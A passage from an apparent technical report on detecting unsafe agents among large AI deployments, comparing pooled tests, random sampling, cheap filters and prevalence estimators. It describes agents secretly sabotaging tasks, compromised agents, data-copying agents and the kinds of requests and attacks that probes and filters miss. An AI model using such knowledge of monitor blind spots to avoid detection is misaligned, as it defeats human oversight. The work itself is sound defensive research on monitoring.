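Checking consequences is the strongest of these defences where it is possible. The developer looks for an effect that the agent cannot avoid if it does the harm, rather than for signs of bad intentions in a transcript. An attacker that floods a service has to overload something, and a car that fails to return power reduces the total at the substation. An agent that transfers money to the wrong account changes the bank's records, which the agent usually cannot edit. These effects play the same role as the marks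 that colluders cannot change.

A developer can also easily check many of these effects for a whole group without reading any transcripts, for example by comparing a bank balance with the expected total. If the two differ, the developer can follow up using the bank's record of each payment rather than what the agents wrote.

Some harms have no effect that the developer can measure in time. A hidden back door in a program does nothing until someone uses it. An agent that copies a customer list leaves the original unchanged, and the developer may learn of the theft only if an invented customer from the list turns up elsewhere.

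## Sampling, cheap filters and prevalence estimates

Pooling takes far less work than fully checking every agent, but a developer can also reduce the work by checking only a random sample, or by running a cheap filter on every agent and fully checking the ones it flags. Pooling is worth using only where it beats both alternatives.

### Random samples and the rule of three

Suppose a developer checks n randomly chosen agents, the checks make no errors, and all n agents are safe. If a share p of the population is unsafe, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. With 95% confidence, the developer can rule out any p that would make this chance smaller than 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

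n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit on p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 clean checks, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of agents are unsafe. After 30,000 clean checks, the limit falls to 0.01%.

The same formula gives the sample size needed to find at least one unsafe agent. For a 95% chance, the developer needs about 3/p checks, or 30,000 when p is 0.01%. This number is the same for a population of one million or ten million, and it doesn't change if the unsafe agents cluster in a few deployments, provided the developer draws agents at random from the whole population. The developer can run all the checks at once.

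Monitor errors make the sample less informative. With a monitor of sensitivity s, the developer needs 3/(sp) checks, which is 37,500 at 80% sensitivity. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the monitor would flag 1,500 agents in a sample of 30,000 safe ones, and the developer would have to investigate them all before concluding that the sample was clean.

Sampling is a poor way to find individual unsafe agents. If 100 agents in a million are unsafe, checking a random sample of 30,000 would find only about three of them.

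A developer can also pool the sample. If 300 random pools of 100 agents all test negative, the developer can draw the same conclusion as from 30,000 negative individual tests, as long as the pooled test is equally sensitive.

### What a filter costs

If a filter costs c₁ per agent, flags a share f of agents, and a full check costs c₂, the average cost per agent is

c₁ + f·c₂.

*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) uses an equivalent formula for sending questions to a cheap language model first and to an expensive one only when necessary. It notes that this is not always cheaper than using the expensive model for everything. In agent screening, the filter saves money only if it clears a larger share of agents than c₁/c₂.

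Suppose the filter takes 1% as much work as a full check and flags 2% of agents, which then get full checks. The total work per agent is 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03 full checks. Two-stage pooling takes about 2√p full checks per agent, so it needs less work only when p is below about 0.02%, or one unsafe agent in 5,000.

The table compares the methods for a million agents, 100 of them unsafe. It assumes that full checks and pooled tests make no errors and that the filter misses a tenth of the unsafe agents.

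| Method | Cost in full checks | Unsafe agents found |
|---|---|---|
| Full check of every agent | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Random sample | 30,000 | 3 |
| Filter, then full check | 30,000 | 90 |
| Two-stage pooling | 20,000 | 100 |

The work this filter takes hardly depends on the prevalence, because when unsafe agents are rare, nearly all the agents it flags are safe. Pooling takes less work as unsafe agents get rarer, but if 5% of clean pools test positive, it always takes the work of more than 0.05 full checks per agent, so this filter takes less work at any prevalence.

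According to *Agentic Security* (2026), if the stages of a two-stage system err independently, the system's sensitivity is the product of the stages' sensitivities, and its false-positive rate is the product of their false-positive rates. Suppose 1,000 agents in a million are unsafe, and the filter flags 20,000 agents, including 900 of the unsafe ones. A full check with 98% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate then confirms 882 unsafe agents and raises about 955 false alarms. At the same error rates, pools of 30 found 960 unsafe agents but raised 3,800 false alarms and took 111,000 tests, nearly four times the cost of the filter design.

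As with repeated readings by one monitor, the benefit shrinks when both stages make the same mistakes. *Agentic Security* warns that this tends to happen when the stages are two differently worded prompts to the same family of models.

### Filters in use

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version of Anthropic's filters for conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A small model read every exchange and passed about 10% of them to a model three times as expensive. The cost formula gives a total of 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 times the cost of using the larger model on everything. The small model accounts for 77% of that total, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report.

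The researchers then replaced the small model with a probe, which takes almost no compute to run. The probe passed 5.5% of traffic on to the larger model. By the formula, this should cut relative compute from 0.43 to 0.055, and they measured the predicted reduction of about eightfold. The system would have refused 0.05% of queries in a month of real traffic. People spent more than 1,700 hours trying to get past it and found one serious weakness. The errors of the probe and the larger model were also more independent of each other than those of two language-model classifiers.

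These filters screen what users ask and what the chatbot answers. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise when a model states something it believes to be false. They tested the probes on agents that had an ordinary task and a secret instruction to do something harmful. After each step, they added a question asking whether the agent had done anything the user had not requested. They filled in the answer, first as "Yes" and then as "No", and compared the probe's scores for the two.

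At a threshold that allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless steps, the best probe flagged 46% to 73% of the steps after the sabotage began, depending on which of three large models ran the agent. The probe usually did better than language-model monitors that read the agent's actions, and it used far less compute. Raising the false-alarm rate to 5% increased the highest figure from 73% to 94%.

A false-alarm rate per step can be misleading because each agent takes many steps. The agents running one of the three models averaged 31 steps per session. If false alarms were independent, a 1% rate per step would flag about 27% of safe agents at least once. Flagging only 2% would require a rate of about one step in 1,500. In practice, false alarms probably cluster in the same sessions, which would reduce the number of agents flagged. The probe also has several chances to catch a saboteur. Hollinsworth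 and colleagues warn that false positives may be a problem in real deployments.

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, measured error rates per agent. Their filter, AcMAS, looks for agents that an attacker has compromised:

1. It records a model's internal representation at the end of each response in a set of harmless sessions, and averages these to get a picture of normal work.
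2. It makes the same recording for each new response.
3. It flags the agent if the new representation points in a sufficiently different direction from the average.

In teams of 8 to 80 agents, AcMAS caught 92% to 95% of compromised agents and flagged 4% to 7% of the others. It added 0.22% to the computing time. If a full check took as much computing time as running the agent, screening with AcMAS and then fully checking the flagged agents would take the equivalent of about 0.05 full checks per agent. Error-free two-stage pooling would take less time only at prevalences below about 0.07%.

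Up to 40% of the agents in these experiments were compromised, but at a prevalence of 0.1%, nearly all the flags would be false alarms. The attackers used planted instructions, manipulated tools and false memories, and an agent that misbehaves on its own might look different internally. AcMAS became less accurate when the agents' tasks changed, until the researchers added harmless examples of the new tasks. They did not test it against attackers who gradually shift what looks normal.

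Filters that run during a session can also stop an agent before it finishes, whereas a pooled test has to wait for every member's results and then for the follow-up.

### What a filter misses

An agent that the filter clears never gets a full check, so the whole system cannot be more sensitive than the filter. *WebOverlay* (2026) searched 2,364 web pages for pop-up overlays. A lightweight filter halved the number of pages sent to the main model but missed about a third of the real overlays. The authors recommend running the main model on every page when a miss would have serious consequences.

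A filter can miss far more of some kinds of request than its average sensitivity suggests. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on requests for help with cyberattacks. Their main probe missed 2% of the requests that used well-known tricks for getting around safeguards, 26% of those spread over several turns of a conversation, and 42% of those that a language model had worked into a story.

Trained filters have particular trouble with unfamiliar attacks. In *Escalate or Close* (2026), a filter passed the most suspicious 20% of web traffic to a stronger model. On one type of attack absent from the training data, the stronger model caught 99% of cases without a filter, but the system caught 19% with one filter and 79% with another. With a filter made of fixed rules, the system caught 97%. But with the same rules, it caught only 29% of recent attacks that bypassed a login, because the filter rated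 most of them no more suspicious than harmless traffic.

Filters that look for anything unusual can catch some behaviour that nobody thought to list. Pogorelec gives the example of an agent that retrieves a company's entire product catalogue by asking for a hundred items at a time. No single request breaks a rule, but the pattern is unusual enough for Google's statistical scan to flag it. Such filters would still miss an unsafe agent whose activity looks ordinary.

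A developer can estimate how many unsafe agents a filter misses by fully checking a random sample of the agents it cleared. This takes many checks when unsafe agents are very rare. With 100 unsafe agents in a million, a sample of 30,000 would double the work of the filter design above. It would find at least one missed agent about 94% of the time if the filter had missed 90 of them, but only about 27% of the time if it had missed ten.

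Some developers prefer to monitor everything. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, OpenAI monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use outside the company for signs of misalignment, which takes significant computing power.

### Using a filter to choose the sample

A filter can also improve a prevalence estimate without deciding which agents are safe. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this to estimate how often its users see posts that break its rules. Posts with higher risk scores are more likely to enter the daily sample, but every post has some chance. Pinterest then weights each sampled post in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, which removes the bias from uneven sampling.

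Suppose 1,000 agents in a million are unsafe and a filter flags 20,000 agents, including 800 of the unsafe ones. The developer fully checks 5,000 of the flagged agents and 5,000 of the other 980,000. Each unsafe agent found in the flagged sample counts as four, and each one found in the other sample counts as 196. On average, the flagged sample contains 200 unsafe agents and the other contains about one, so the average estimate is 800 + 200 = 1,000.

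The standard error is about 20% of the true number, compared with 32% for 10,000 agents drawn with equal probability. The weighted design also finds about 201 unsafe agents instead of ten. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unsafe agents that the filter missed, because each one in the sample adds 196 to the estimate.

False positives inflate the estimate, so the developer should correct for them. If a monitor with sensitivity s and false-positive rate φ flags a share y of a random sample, the standard correction, known as Rogan–Gladen, is

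p = (y − φ)/(s − φ).

Any error in φ passes almost unchanged into the estimate. Pinterest applies the correction when φ exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate.

### Estimating prevalence from pools

Pooled tests can also estimate prevalence. If agents go into pools of g at random, a pool is clean with probability (1 − p)^g. When x of m pools test positive, the observed share of clean pools is 1 − x/m. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives

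p̂ = 1 − (1 − x/m)^(1/g).

If 20 of 200 pools test positive and each pool holds 100 agents, the estimated prevalence is 1 − 0.9^0.01, or 0.105%. Assuming one unsafe agent per positive pool gives nearly the same figure, 0.1%. If 100 of the pools test positive, the formula gives 0.69% but the simpler method gives only 0.5%, because many of the positive pools contain more than one unsafe agent.

Entomologists use this formula to estimate what share of mosquitoes carry a virus, by grinding up batches of insects and testing each batch. Seed laboratories use it to estimate the share of genetically modified seeds in a shipment. They don't need to know which insect or seed was responsible, so they don't follow up the positive batches, and the estimate takes only one round of tests.

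Pooling can greatly reduce the number of tests needed to estimate a low prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.01%, getting the standard error down to 20% of the estimate requires a sample of about 250,000 agents, of which about 25 would be unsafe. That takes 250,000 individual checks or about 2,500 tests on pools of 100. Pooling saves no work if a monitor has to read every transcript in the pool, so it is best suited to tests such as totals measured at a shared gateway.

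Dilution makes the estimate too low. Suppose the true prevalence is 0.1%, each pool holds 100 agents, and the test detects only 60% of the pools that contain an unsafe agent. About 9.5% of pools contain one, but only 5.7% test positive, so the formula gives 0.059%. A developer can check for dilution by repeating the test with smaller pools. If the estimated prevalence rises by more than chance would explain, dilution is a likely cause. The developer can then measure the test's sensitivity on pools with known contents and apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to the share of positive pools before using the formula.

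False positives inflate prevalence estimates less in pooled testing than in individual testing. With 98% sensitivity, a 5% false-positive rate and a true prevalence of 0.01%, uncorrected individual tests would give an estimate of about 5%, roughly 500 times too high. Uncorrected pools of 100 with the same error rates would give 0.061%, only about six times too high, because each false positive is spread over 100 agents.

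This formula requires agents to be assigned to pools at random. Grouping them by deployment puts unsafe agents together in fewer pools, so the formula would underestimate how many agents are unsafe.

### Estimating rare outputs of one model

Researchers have also found a way to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer when such answers are too rare to count directly. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, published in April, use importance sampling:

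1. They alter the model's internal representations as it runs, which produces an unsafe version that gives harmful answers much more often.
2. They sample answers to one prompt from the unsafe version, and another model judges which are harmful.
3. They weight each harmful answer by the probability that the original model would give it, divided by the probability that the unsafe version would.
4. The sum of the weights, divided by the number of samples, estimates how often the original model gives a harmful answer to that prompt.

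For example, suppose the original model answers harmfully once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version once in ten. Suppose also, for simplicity, that every harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version, so each gets a weight of 1/1,000. A sample of 500 answers from the unsafe version would contain about 50 harmful ones, giving an estimate of (50 × 1/1,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 from the original model would usually contain none.

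In tests on five small models, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting. Direct counting also showed that testing each question only once can miss rare harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when it always chose the most likely next word. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each question, 74% of the questions got at least one harmful answer.

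However, each estimate applies to one model and one prompt. A population of agents has many different instructions, tools and tasks, and small differences can greatly change the risk. Rewording one question about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4, another of the models, from less than one in a million to 19%. Angell and colleagues could use estimates for some questions to predict the worst risk among others of the same kind, but a developer would need a realistic sample of the agents' tasks to do the same.

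The method also examines new answers from an altered model, not the work of existing agents, so it can't identify which of a million agents has misbehaved. The researchers tested it only on single answers from models without extended reasoning. They suggest extending the method to longer interactions by multiplying the weights from each turn, but over hundreds of turns the product could vary so much that a few samples would dominate the estimate. The developer also needs access to the model's internals.

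### Matching the method to the question

To find out whether any agent is unsafe, a developer should usually start by running a filter on every agent. If a hundred are unsafe, even a filter that catches only 30% of them would flag about 30, and one confirmed case is enough to show that an unsafe agent exists. If the filter finds nothing, a random sample provides better reassurance, because the rule of three holds whether or not the misbehaviour looks suspicious to a filter. The sampled agents still need a full check that can recognise the misbehaviour.

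A random sample is the best default for estimating how many agents are unsafe, and a filter can make the estimate more precise by setting which agents are more likely to be sampled. Pooling requires fewer tests if a pooled test takes few resources and the developer has measured its errors. Importance sampling is useful before deployment, when there are no agents to sample yet and the developer wants to know how a model might respond to particular prompts.

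Identifying which agents are unsafe requires some test of every agent. The benchmark for pooling is a filter followed by full checks, which uses few resources at any prevalence and can work while the agents are running. Pooling is better when unsafe agents are rarer than about one in 5,000 and the pooled test is accurate and uses few resources, or when no filter can detect the misbehaviour but a test of the whole group can.
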